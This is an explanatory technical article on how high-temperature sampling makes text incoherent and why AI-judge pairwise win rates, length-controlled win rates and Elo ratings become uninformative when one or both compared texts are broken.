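# Why AI judges' pairwise win rates fail when the compared texts are incoherent

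## How high temperature breaks text, and how a judge turns two texts into a win rate

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model scores every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling method uses the scores to choose one. The method's temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Low temperatures keep the text close to the most likely continuation. Higher temperatures make rarer words more common, which is useful for writing fiction or getting many different answers to one question, but past some point the text becomes incoherent.

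Since about 2023, researchers have often compared sampling methods by having a second language model, the judge, read the outputs. The judge picks the better of two texts, and a method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. At high temperatures, one of the texts may no longer be coherent language (degenerate text), or both may not be (a broken pair), but a judge told to name a winner will usually still name one. How useful that verdict is depends on how the text broke and how the judging format counts the answer.

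### From scores to a token

Write $u_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between tokens' scores. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $\exp((u_i-u_j)/T)$, so a lead of 15 points makes a token about 3.3 million times likelier than its rival at $T=1$, but only about 1,800 times likelier at $T=2$. Odds of 1,800 to one against each rival are unsafe because the probabilities of all the other tokens in the vocabulary add up.

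As an example, a vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, with one good token that scores 15 and 49,999 others, the tail, that each score 0. At $T=1$ the good token contributes $e^{15}$, about 3,269,000, to the sum in the denominator and the tail contributes 49,999, so the good token has a probability of 98.5%. At $T=1.5$ its contribution drops to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and its probability to 30.6%. At $T=2$ it contributes about 1,800 and has a probability of 3.5%. Each tail token then has only about one chance in 52,000, but together they have 96.5% of the probability. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, likewise explains that sampling from the full distribution produces incoherent text because there are so many odd options, even though each one is improbable.

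Truncation samplers try to cut the tail off before the draw. The oldest of the three common rules, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens:

$$V_{k} = \text{the } k \text{ tokens with the largest } p_i$$

Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it under the name nucleus sampling:

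$$V_{p} = \text{the smallest set } V \text{ with } \sum_{i \in V} p_i \ge p$$

Min-p is newer, and its reported gains at high temperature are in dispute. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, defined it by comparing each token with the likeliest one:

$$V_{\text{min-}p} = \{\, i : p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_j p_j \,\}$$

After the cut, all three rules divide the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draw from what is left. For the 50,000-token example the rules give very different results:

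| Temperature | Good token's probability | Tail tokens expected in 200 draws, no truncation | Tail tokens that top-p (0.9) admits | Tail tokens that min-p (0.1) admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 30.6% | 139 | about 42,800 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 193 | about 44,800 | 0 |

Top-p fails here because it must keep enough tokens to cover 90% of the probability. The good token supplies only 3.5%, so the remaining 86.5% has to come from many unlikely tokens in the tail. After rescaling, the good token's chance is 3.9%, barely higher than with no truncation. Min-p keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. At $T=2$ that threshold is 0.35%, which excludes a tail token with 0.002%. Top-k with $k=50$ would keep 49 tail tokens and give the good one a 97.4% chance, which still produces about five stray tokens in every 200.

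The order of temperature and truncation also matters. The implementation that Nguyen and colleagues describe applies temperature first. If it applied top-p first, at $T=1$, it would keep only the good token, and temperature would then have no effect.

The example favors min-p, though, because no token in it scores between 0 and 15. The min-p rule keeps every token whose score is within $T \ln(1/p_{\text{base}})$ points of the best one. With a base of 0.1, that is 2.3 points at $T=1$, 4.6 at $T=2$ and 6.9 at $T=3$, so the range widens as the temperature rises. Real score distributions slope down gradually, and *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) shows both top-p and min-p admitting more low-probability tokens as the temperature rises on a single distribution. Real models also show the flattening. In one prompt about rainbows from Nguyen and colleagues, the probability of the obvious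 next word, "light", falls from 98.3% at temperature 1 to 34.4% at temperature 3.

### How one bad token leads to the next

The model computes each distribution from everything that stands before it, including its own earlier output. The probability of a whole text is a product,

$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}),$$

and ordinary sampling has no step for taking a token back. Once a stray token is in, it becomes part of the context for every later choice. The model now has to continue a passage unlike the ones it learned from, its scores are less likely to single out a good continuation, and the next stray token gets easier to draw. The table above leaves this out. It assumes that the good token keeps its 15-point lead at every step, whatever came before, so it probably understates the damage.

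Holtzman and colleagues saw the effect at temperature 1, in 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model with about 760 million parameters. When they sampled from the full distribution, the model assigned lower probability, on average, to its own text than to text written by people. They think that drawing too many unlikely tokens leaves the model unable to return to normal prose.

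The resulting text varies in how incoherent it is. In mild cases, it is still grammatical but no longer makes sense. Asked to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large wrote of cattle that "speak huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". In severe cases, the words don't even form phrases. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) includes a sample from temperature 10 with runs such as "guarantees easiest reeling coin Lung". That model replaces tokens inside an existing passage, whereas a chatbot writes from left to right, but the resulting word salad looks much the same.

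Models trained on several languages also mix scripts. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) examined Llama-2-7b-chat's translations from English into Chinese. At temperature 1, a film-like title in Chinese characters already contained the non-word "amentalion". At 1.5, the sample output repeated the English source sentence, then added "China Catholicstructor" and several brackets. The translations averaged 1.2 times as many characters as the source at temperature 1, and 45.6 times as many at 1.5. A likely reason is that a model stops when it draws a special end-of-text token, and high temperature evens out the probabilities across the vocabulary, so the model is less likely to draw that token where the text should end.

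Repetition loops are also degenerate text, but they come mostly from too little randomness. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the same unicorn story using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, which keeps the loop going.

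The temperature at which text breaks down depends on the model, the task, the length of the answer and the truncation rule. Llama-2-7b-chat had collapsed by 1.5. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), where a language model played shoppers choosing between brands of nappies, the answers turned nonsensical only above 1.8. A reader therefore can't tell from the temperature alone whether the texts in a comparison were broken.

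### One comparison, from prompt to win rate

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether sampler A produces better answers than sampler B. Each sampler produces an answer to every prompt in a test set. For each prompt, the judge then receives a single text containing the prompt, both answers under neutral labels, and instructions.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of those instructions. The judge is to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. It then writes a short explanation and finishes with one of three codes, which mean that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A tie can mean that both answers are excellent or that both are useless, and because both cases get the same code, whoever adds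 up the verdicts cannot tell them apart.

Other formats don't let the judge declare a tie. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, originally asked its GPT-4 judge to rank the two answers by preference, which forces a choice. It awards each side half a win only if the two outputs are identical, which two independent pieces of word salad never will be. Its second version calculates the preference from the judge's token probabilities, so an answer the judge prefers with 70% probability gets 0.7 of a win.

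Judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour a text because it comes first or second. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice at temperature 0.7, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%. Zheng and colleagues call the test a hard one, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but it shows that order can sway a judge when quality gives it little basis for choosing.

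Swapping the order is the most common remedy, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce such biases. The researcher runs every pair twice, once in each order, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts differ, the pair is a tie. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) still use this method in *No Free Labels*. AlpacaEval instead runs each pair once, in random order, which takes half as many judgments. Position may still determine individual verdicts, but over many prompts the bias favors neither side.

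The verdicts then add up to a percentage:

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A method with 400 wins, 100 ties and 305 losses against another has a win rate of 55.9%, counting each tie as half a win. The other method's win rate is 44.1%. A method compared with its own outputs scores 50%.

In practice, the judge may never compare A and B directly. The number of pairings grows quickly with the number of methods (ten methods make 45), so most benchmarks compare each method with a single set of reference outputs. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used text-davinci-003's answers to 805 instructions. AlpacaEval used a lightly edited version of those instructions and later replaced the reference answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Researchers then infer the difference between A and B from their scores against the reference.

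The choice of reference outputs determines whether the judge sees one broken text or two at high temperature. A collapsed sampler's output is the only broken text in the pair when the reference answer is fluent, but both texts are broken when the reference also comes from a high-temperature run.

### Taking length out of the win rate

Judges also tend to prefer long answers. This was a large enough problem on AlpacaEval that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) built a correction for it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They asked a GPT-4 preview model, the benchmark's fixed opponent, to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's standard answers, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

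The correction asks what the win rate would have been if both outputs had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

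Here $q$ is the predicted chance that the output $z_m$ of model $m$ beats the output $z_b$ of the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$, and std is the standard deviation of the length differences. The model term captures general quality. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others, with $\gamma_x$ estimated jointly from all the models on the leaderboard. The tanh in the length term makes extra length matter less as the difference grows. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and three give 0.995. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

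As an invented example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The predicted win rate is then logistic(0.2), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model goes from winning more than half of its comparisons to winning fewer than half.

On ordinary answers, the correction reduced the gap between win rates under concise and detailed prompts, which now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length-controlled win rates have since become a standard measure for samplers too. Tan and colleagues, for instance, report them for stories sampled at temperatures up to 2.

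The length-controlled win rate adjusts only for length and has no term for coherence, and Dubois and colleagues do not claim that it solves other problems with judges. It also has a weakness that may matter for broken text. Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own metric by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters wherever they were not clearly better than the baseline's. These mostly useless answers had a plain win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and adjusted for it. Penalizing the length coefficient lowered the figure to 12.2%. High-temperature sampling could accidentally cause the same confusion with long outputs. If the broken outputs are also the longest, the regression could attribute their losses to length instead of incoherence. This is an inference from how the regression works, since the published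 test covered only deliberate truncation.

### Why researchers came to trust judges

AI judges were attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's 805 answers with the reference answers. With an AI judge, AlpacaEval's second version makes as many comparisons for under $10, in less than three minutes. Older automatic measures were also cheap, but they score an output by its overlap with a reference answer, and an open-ended request ("write a travel blog post about Hawaii") has no single right answer. AI judges also explain their verdicts, so a researcher can check the reasoning.

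Win rates from AI judges would be of little use if the judges disagreed with people, but in two studies they agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. In AlpacaFarm, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built by prompting OpenAI models in different ways, matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker matched it 66% of the time.

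All of these comparisons used answers that people could read. The AlpacaFarm systems sampled at temperature 0.7, except for one method that picked the best of many drafts sampled at 1.0. The weakest model in the study by Zheng and colleagues was LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. In a published example, it repeats itself and barely answers the question, but it still writes recognisable English phrases, and GPT-4 rightly prefers the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when the two models differed most in quality, and about 70% of the time when they were most evenly matched, compared with 50% for random guessing.

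An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the examples used to train a model or validate a method. Word salad is out of distribution for judges, at least relative to the examples used to validate them, and a pair of broken texts is even more so. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on software tasks, describes earlier research on text judges as "preference alignment over fluent output", and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cautions that the well-known 80% agreement figure does not carry over to every domain.

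An AI judge can agree poorly with human experts even when the text is fluent. Krumdick and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers to a question was correct, and gave it its own answer to the same question as a guide. Most of the questions were about finance. On the questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement with human experts was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

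## When only one text is broken

Judges almost never make a mistake when one text is fluent and the other is word salad. The resulting win rate can show that a sampler has collapsed, but not how badly, and it cannot rank several collapsed samplers.

### Judges put the broken text last

Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, with no truncation. About a third of the prompts were story openings from an online writing forum, a third asked for creative uses of an object, and a third asked the model to continue a scene. Each answer could be up to 300 tokens long.

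Two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity, with ties allowed. Their instructions were to penalise incoherence, switches between languages and disconnected technical jargon, and to read each answer to the end. The answers appeared in random order for each prompt. GPT-4o ranked the answer from temperature 1.5 last on 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini did so on all 500. Three of the paper's co-authors ranked the answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures, and also ranked the 1.5 answer last essentially every time.

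The token records show that the answers at temperature 1.5 were badly broken. After temperature was applied, 95% of the probability was on about one token at the lower settings and about 131 tokens at 1.5. Parupudi and colleagues also defined a plausible set for each step, the smallest group of tokens holding 90% of the probability before temperature was applied. After it was applied, that set held 98.2% of the probability at 0.8 but only 86.8% at 1.5, which left about 13% on tokens outside the set.

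These figures understate the damage because, at temperature 1.5, the researchers kept only the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. Of the tokens the model drew, 88.4% came from outside those 200. At temperature 0.8, where the researchers kept the top 100, 0.09% came from outside.

One of their measurements also supports the idea that broken text makes the next token worse. They counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability before temperature was applied, at the steps where the model was most confident (the 10th percentile of each answer). The count averaged 1.0 at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8, and they report that every measure was at least ten times more extreme at 1.5. Temperature can't change this count directly, so the likely cause is the garbled text the model was continuing.

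The judges' near-perfect record therefore applies to text that was close to noise, and to judges instructed to look for incoherence. Parupudi and colleagues wrote those instructions because earlier research on creative writing had found that judges were too generous to answers that start well and become incoherent later. They did not test a plain "which is more creative?" prompt, or any temperature between 0.8 and 1.5, where such answers would be more common.

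Two other papers suggest that judges also notice incoherence when they rate one text at a time. In *Top-H Decoding* (2025), which proposes another truncation sampler, GPT-4o scored stories from three small models for creativity and coherence, and the coherence scores of top-p's stories fell markedly as the temperature rose. That test used only three prompts, with five repeats of each setting. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) deliberately damaged texts in nine ways, and two judges with prompts written for the purpose detected all nine at the highest severity.

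### What the agreement figures measure

Parupudi and colleagues also report that their judges agree with people better than people agree with each other. Their measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and gives 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula for $n$ items is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

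where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. With three items this simplifies to $1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum d_i^2$.

Suppose two rankers both put the broken text last. If they also agree about the other two texts, the correlation is 1. If they disagree, their ranks for each of those texts differ by one place, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.5. Two rankers who order the fluent texts at random will therefore average 0.75, although they share no opinion about creativity.

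The three people's rankings had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other. Ignoring ties, they would get that figure by ordering the fluent texts the same way 54% of the time. The answers from temperatures 0.3 and 0.8 were close in quality, and each person's average ranks for the two differed by no more than 0.05, so this low agreement doesn't mean that they ranked carelessly.

GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.79 and 0.80 against the majority ranking of the three people. Averaging the two judges' ranks raised the correlation to 0.83, which Parupudi and colleagues compare with the human 0.77. Most of that correlation again comes from agreement on last place. Some of the rest probably comes from ties. When the judges order the two fluent texts in opposite ways, averaging their ranks produces a tie. A ranking that ties the fluent texts and puts the broken one last scores 0.866 against any strict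 ranking with the same last place, compared with 0.75 on average from guessing the order of the fluent texts.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how often that happened. The correlation between the two judges averaged 0.794, and the first-place counts imply that GPT-4o declared a tie for first on about 10 prompts and Gemini on about 69. These figures are consistent with the judges ordering the fluent answers the same way on about 47% of prompts and in opposite ways on about 37%, with one judge declaring a tie on the rest.

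The same arithmetic explains the paper's main result. Parupudi and colleagues looked for a measurement of the token probabilities that would predict the creativity ranking, and the best one was the count described above. It averages 1.0 at both 0.3 and 0.8, so it can't distinguish the two fluent answers, yet it correlates at 0.918 with the averaged judges and at 0.870 with the human majority.

A detector that only picked out the broken text would do about as well. It would score 0.866 against a strict human ranking. Against the averaged judges, who would be tied on about 37% of prompts, it would score roughly

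$$0.63 \times 0.866 + 0.37 \times 1 = 0.916.$$

Parupudi and colleagues acknowledge that the clean separation of temperature 1.5 from the other two temperatures drives their correlations. Their results are good evidence that AI judges and people recognise the same broken text, but weak evidence that they agree on finer distinctions.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* compares a judge's ratings with CHORD, an automatic metric, and reports a similar split between easy and hard distinctions. Both ranked human text first, GPT-2 output second, and output from a group of diffusion and flow models third. These models refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. Within this group, CHORD ranked LangFlow above SEDD and MDLM, while the judge ranked it last.

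### Stories against a fluent opponent

Parupudi and colleagues ranked temperatures using a single sampler. Tan and colleagues compared samplers, generating one story per sampler and temperature for each of 100 prompts. They compared each story with a fixed opponent, which was a story from the same model at temperature 1 with no truncation, so the opponent was fluent in most cases.

Their comparison included four kinds of truncation beyond top-p and min-p. Epsilon-sampling removes every token below a fixed probability, here 0.0002, which means that up to 5,000 tokens can survive when the distribution is flat. Eta-sampling uses the same cutoff or a lower one, depending on how spread out the probabilities are. Mirostat keeps adjusting its cutoff as the text grows, to hold the average surprise of the tokens near a target. P-less sampling, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, sets the cutoff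 at the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$V_{\text{p-less}} = \Big\{\, i : p_i \ge \sum_j p_j^2 \,\Big\}$$

In the earlier example with 50,000 tokens, this threshold is about 0.12% at $T=2$, well above the 0.002% of each tail token. A variant, p-less-norm, lowers the threshold slightly. The length-controlled win rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Sampler | Llama-2-7b, T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 | Mistral-7b, T=1 | T=1.5 | T=2 |
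|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p (0.9) | 62.07 | 4.39 | 0.00 | 65.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epsilon | 62.18 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 60.90 | 3.71 | 0.00 |
| Eta | 58.76 | 1.46 | 0.00 | 59.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mirostat | 56.94 | 5.33 | 26.88 | 62.26 | 12.08 | 40.33 |
| Min-p (0.1) | 57.48 | 58.17 | 48.94 | 66.49 | 62.17 | 54.11 |
| P-less | 55.08 | 58.23 | 65.64 | 68.90 | 66.97 | 60.32 |
| P-less-norm | 58.74 | 59.58 | 59.29 | 67.49 | 66.89 | 61.99 |

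With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the differences between samplers on Llama-2-7b at temperature 1 are too small to interpret. The 49-point gap between min-p and top-p at temperature 2 is far too large to be noise. At that temperature, top-p's output had collapsed and min-p's had not, which is the kind of difference judges detect well.

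Tan and colleagues do not name their judge. They cite AlpacaEval as their "automated evaluation framework", but it can run with different judge models, so we can't attribute these win rates to GPT-4 or any other particular model.

They checked one result with people. Three of the paper's authors and three outsiders read pairs of Llama-2-7b stories, one from p-less at temperature 2 and one from the fixed opponent, with four votes per pair. P-less won 58.8% of the majority votes, compared with 65.64% under the AI judge, and 26.9% of pairs ended in a tie. The reported percentages are consistent with 40 wins in 68 untied pairs, and tossing a fair coin for each pair would give p-less at least that many wins about 9% of the time. On the 23.7% of pairs where all four votes agreed, p-less won 72.7%.

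The human votes lean the same way as the judge's, but they aren't conclusive and cover only one row of the table. The paper's introduction says people preferred p-less to "alternative sampling approaches", but they compared it only with untruncated sampling. Nobody voted on stories from top-p, epsilon-sampling or any other collapsed sampler.

### Mirostat's recovery

Mirostat's win rate rises between temperatures 1.5 and 2, from 5.33 to 26.88 on Llama-2-7b and from 12.08 to 40.33 on Mistral-7b. The text may really have improved, or the judge may be wrong, since more randomness should make text worse.

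Mirostat's fallback rule may explain this. When no token passes its cutoff, mirostat picks the most likely one. Tan and colleagues set the target surprise to 4, which in bits corresponds to a token with a probability of one in sixteen. In the 50,000-token example, the good token has a surprise of only 1.7 bits at $T=1.5$, so mirostat would have to let in some tail tokens to bring the average up to 4. At $T=2$ the good token's surprise is 4.8 bits, so mirostat would tighten the cutoff until nothing passed and then pick the good token by default. If real distributions behave similarly, a high enough temperature could push mirostat towards always choosing the most likely token, which tends to give fluent text. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

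Their other experiments give it some support. On all four sets of reasoning questions they tested, Llama-2-7b's average answer under mirostat was shorter at temperature 2 than at 1.5. On graduate-level science questions, the average length fell from 605 to 535, while top-p's rose from 1,523 to 2,996 as its answers ran on into gibberish. With Mistral-7b, the variety of word sequences under mirostat fell slightly on all four sets, which would also be expected if the text were less random.

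The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Llama-2-7b with mirostat improved from 16.1% to 18.8% on the graduate-level questions, but dropped from 18.7% to 6.5% on school mathematics. On eight-option science questions, it fell from 36.1% to 28.0%, still far above top-p's 2.3%. Mirostat's text at temperature 2 was evidently not good, but much of it was still recognizable as language. A judge could reasonably prefer some of those stories to the opponent's, though someone would have to read them to know.

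### Samplers at the floor

Three samplers have a win rate of 0.00 at temperature 2 on both models. This is a floor effect, because a method that loses every comparison can't score lower, however much worse its text gets.

The logistic function used for length control illustrates how much this can hide. Suppose one sampler is 5 points weaker than the opponent on the logistic scale and another is 10 points weaker. The first has a 0.7% chance of winning each comparison, and the second has a 0.005% chance. Over 100 prompts, the first has about an even chance of winning no comparisons, and the second will almost certainly win none. Both could easily be reported as 0.00, even though the second is as far below the first on that scale as the first is below the opponent.

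The reasoning questions show that such differences exist. On Mistral-7b, top-p has a win rate of 0.00 at temperatures 1.5 and 2, but its accuracy on the eight-option science questions was 69.3% at 1.5 and 1.6% at 2. At 1.5 the model could still produce short, correct answers, even though its stories lost every time. Epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling both have a win rate of 0.00 at temperature 2, but epsilon-sampling answered 26.9% of the same questions correctly and eta-sampling 1.9%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so eta-sampling was probably failing to produce a readable answer most of the time.

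These accuracies show that equal win rates at the floor aren't evidence of equally good text. A researcher can conclude from the win rates that min-p did better than top-p, epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling at temperature 2, but can't use them to rank the other three. The accuracies don't show which sampler produced the better stories either, because a story is much longer than an answer to a science question and has more chances to go wrong.

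A weaker opponent, such as the same model sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, would probably raise these samplers' win rates from near zero, but only because the judge would be comparing two incoherent texts.

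## When both texts are broken

In the closest published test, AI judges mostly agreed that incoherent texts were worse than ordinary model output, but they did not agree on which incoherent text was worst. The test, from *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026), did not involve temperature. It entered four generators designed to produce incoherent text in a tournament with trained models and real web text.

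### Text that is incoherent by construction

Franca and Tong wanted to discredit generative perplexity, a metric researchers use to score diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps. The metric measures how well a fixed model, typically GPT-2 Large, predicts each token of the generated text, and lower scores count as better. To show that predictable text can still be bad, they wrote four simple programs that need no training, only counts of the most common tokens and phrases in a large collection of web pages. Each program outputs 1,024 tokens.

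| Generator | How it produces text | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k IID | Draws every token independently from the 64 most common, in proportion to their frequency | "to with of to in at" |
| Mirror | Draws 512 tokens the same way from the 5,000 most common, then repeats them exactly | "marriage year Prime college rights 2 a have consider" |
| Periodic | Lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again | ", the. to of and a in" |
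| Phrase bank | Joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the 5,000 most common | "a matter of time before open flights to US on" |

Periodic has no randomness, so it produces the same text every time. It still scored 19.6 on generative perplexity, close to the 17.1 of real text, and only one of the 12 trained models did better. Phrase bank is the only one of the four that produces stretches of real English, and those stop making sense where one phrase meets the next.

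These texts only roughly approximate high-temperature output. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, but Top-k IID and Periodic use only very common ones. Mirror has a larger vocabulary, so it looks most like the word salad of a collapsed sampler.

### The tournament

The tournament had 21 sources, and Franca and Tong published ratings for 17 of them: the four incoherent generators, the 12 trained models and real text. Four judges, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3, judged the same 16,560 matches. In each match, the judge compared two full-length texts on readability, coherence, naturalness and overall quality. Every pair appeared in both orders.

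The judge could answer that the first text was better, that the second was better, that both were good or that both were bad. This makes the format more informative than a forced choice, or than a single code for every kind of tie. The scoring then discarded the extra information. Franca and Tong converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess, in which every source starts at 1,500 points and gains or loses points after each match:

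$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i \leftarrow R_i + 32\,(s-E_{ij})$$

$E_{ij}$ is the expected score of source $i$ against source $j$, given their ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$. The actual score $s$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for either kind of tie. Source $j$'s rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If two sources both have 1,500 points, a win transfers 16 points and a tie transfers none. If a source with 1,700 points is compared with one with 1,300, its expected score is 0.91, so a "both bad" verdict, which counts as a tie, transfers 13 points from it to the lower-rated source. A judge that keeps answering "both bad" therefore pulls all the ratings towards each other, just as it would by answering "both good".

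| | Nemotron | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 Nano | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches tied | 22% | 58% | 58% | 93% |
| Real text | 2553 | 2091 | 1835 | 1699 |
| Highest trained model | 2026 | 1761 | 1767 | 1532 |
| Lowest trained model | 1447 | 1450 | 1429 | 1478 |
| Phrase bank | 1294 | 1343 | 1404 | 1469 |
| Mirror | 727 | 1220 | 1337 | 1482 |
| Top-k IID | 709 | 1258 | 1216 | 1503 |
| Periodic | 679 | 1271 | 1279 | 1483 |

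The more often a judge declared a tie, the narrower its range of ratings. Nemotron's ratings run from 679 to 2,553, a spread of 1,874 points. The spread is 871 points for DeepSeek, 619 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 230 for MiniMax-M3, or 63 for MiniMax-M3 if real text is excluded. Ratings from different judges aren't on a common scale, so a 1,500 from one can't be compared with a 1,500 from another.

Nearly all of MiniMax-M3's ties were "both bad" verdicts, but few of them can have been on pairs in which both texts were incoherent, because only 6 of the 136 possible pairings among the 17 published sources match two incoherent generators. Since MiniMax-M3 answered "both bad" in most of the tournament, it must also have rejected pairs of texts from trained models. Franca and Tong do not report tie rates for the six incoherent pairings separately, so we don't know how often any judge rejected both texts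 when both were incoherent.

In MiniMax-M3's ratings, real text finished about 209 points above the typical generator. That corresponds to an expected score of 0.77, or winning 54% of matches and tying the rest. If the schedule was even, about one match in ten involved real text, and real text's wins would make up about 5 percentage points of the 7% of matches with a decisive verdict. On this rough estimate, MiniMax-M3 could tell real text from generated text but almost never chose between two generated texts.

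MiniMax-M3's ratings put Top-k IID, a stream of random common words, third out of 21 sources, behind only real text and the best trained model. An ordinary left-to-right language model came twentieth, 25 points lower. Top-k IID ranked so high partly because nearly every match was a tie, so a generator could come third by staying close to the 1,500 points it started with.

### Four judges, four orders

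The other three judges all rated every incoherent generator below every trained model, though GPT-5.4 Nano put Phrase bank only 25 points below the weakest one. They also agreed that Phrase bank was the best of the incoherent four, which is plausible, since its fragments are real phrases. They did not agree on how to rank the other three generators, and MiniMax-M3 produced yet another order:

| Judge | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
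|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Mirror | Top-k IID | Periodic |
| DeepSeek | Periodic | Top-k IID | Mirror |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mirror | Periodic | Top-k IID |
| MiniMax-M3 | Top-k IID | Periodic | Mirror |

DeepSeek's order is the reverse of Nemotron's, and MiniMax-M3's is the reverse of GPT-5.4 Nano's, so for any two of these generators, two judges rate one higher and two rate the other higher. Four judges picking at random from the six possible orders would all choose different orders about 28% of the time, so we might expect this result if the ratings carried no shared information about these three generators.

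The judges don't necessarily hold firm and opposite views, since some of the gaps are tiny. MiniMax-M3 separates Periodic from Mirror by one point, and DeepSeek separates Periodic from Top-k IID by 13. One decisive match between two equally rated sources changes the gap between them by 32 points, so a single verdict late in the schedule could reverse several of these placings. The same verdicts in a different order would also give different final Elo ratings.

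The update rule allows a rough estimate of this noise. Even if a source's quality and its opponents' ratings never change, its own rating keeps drifting with each result. Without ties, the standard deviation of that drift is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{32 \times 400}{2 \ln 10}} \approx 53 \text{ points.}$$

Ties reduce the noise in a rating. For evenly matched sources, it falls to about 34 points when 58% of matches are tied and about 14 when 93% are. The gap between two ratings is about 1.4 times as noisy as either rating. By this measure, the differences among the three generators could easily be chance, except for the 121 points by which GPT-5.4 Nano rates Mirror above Top-k IID.

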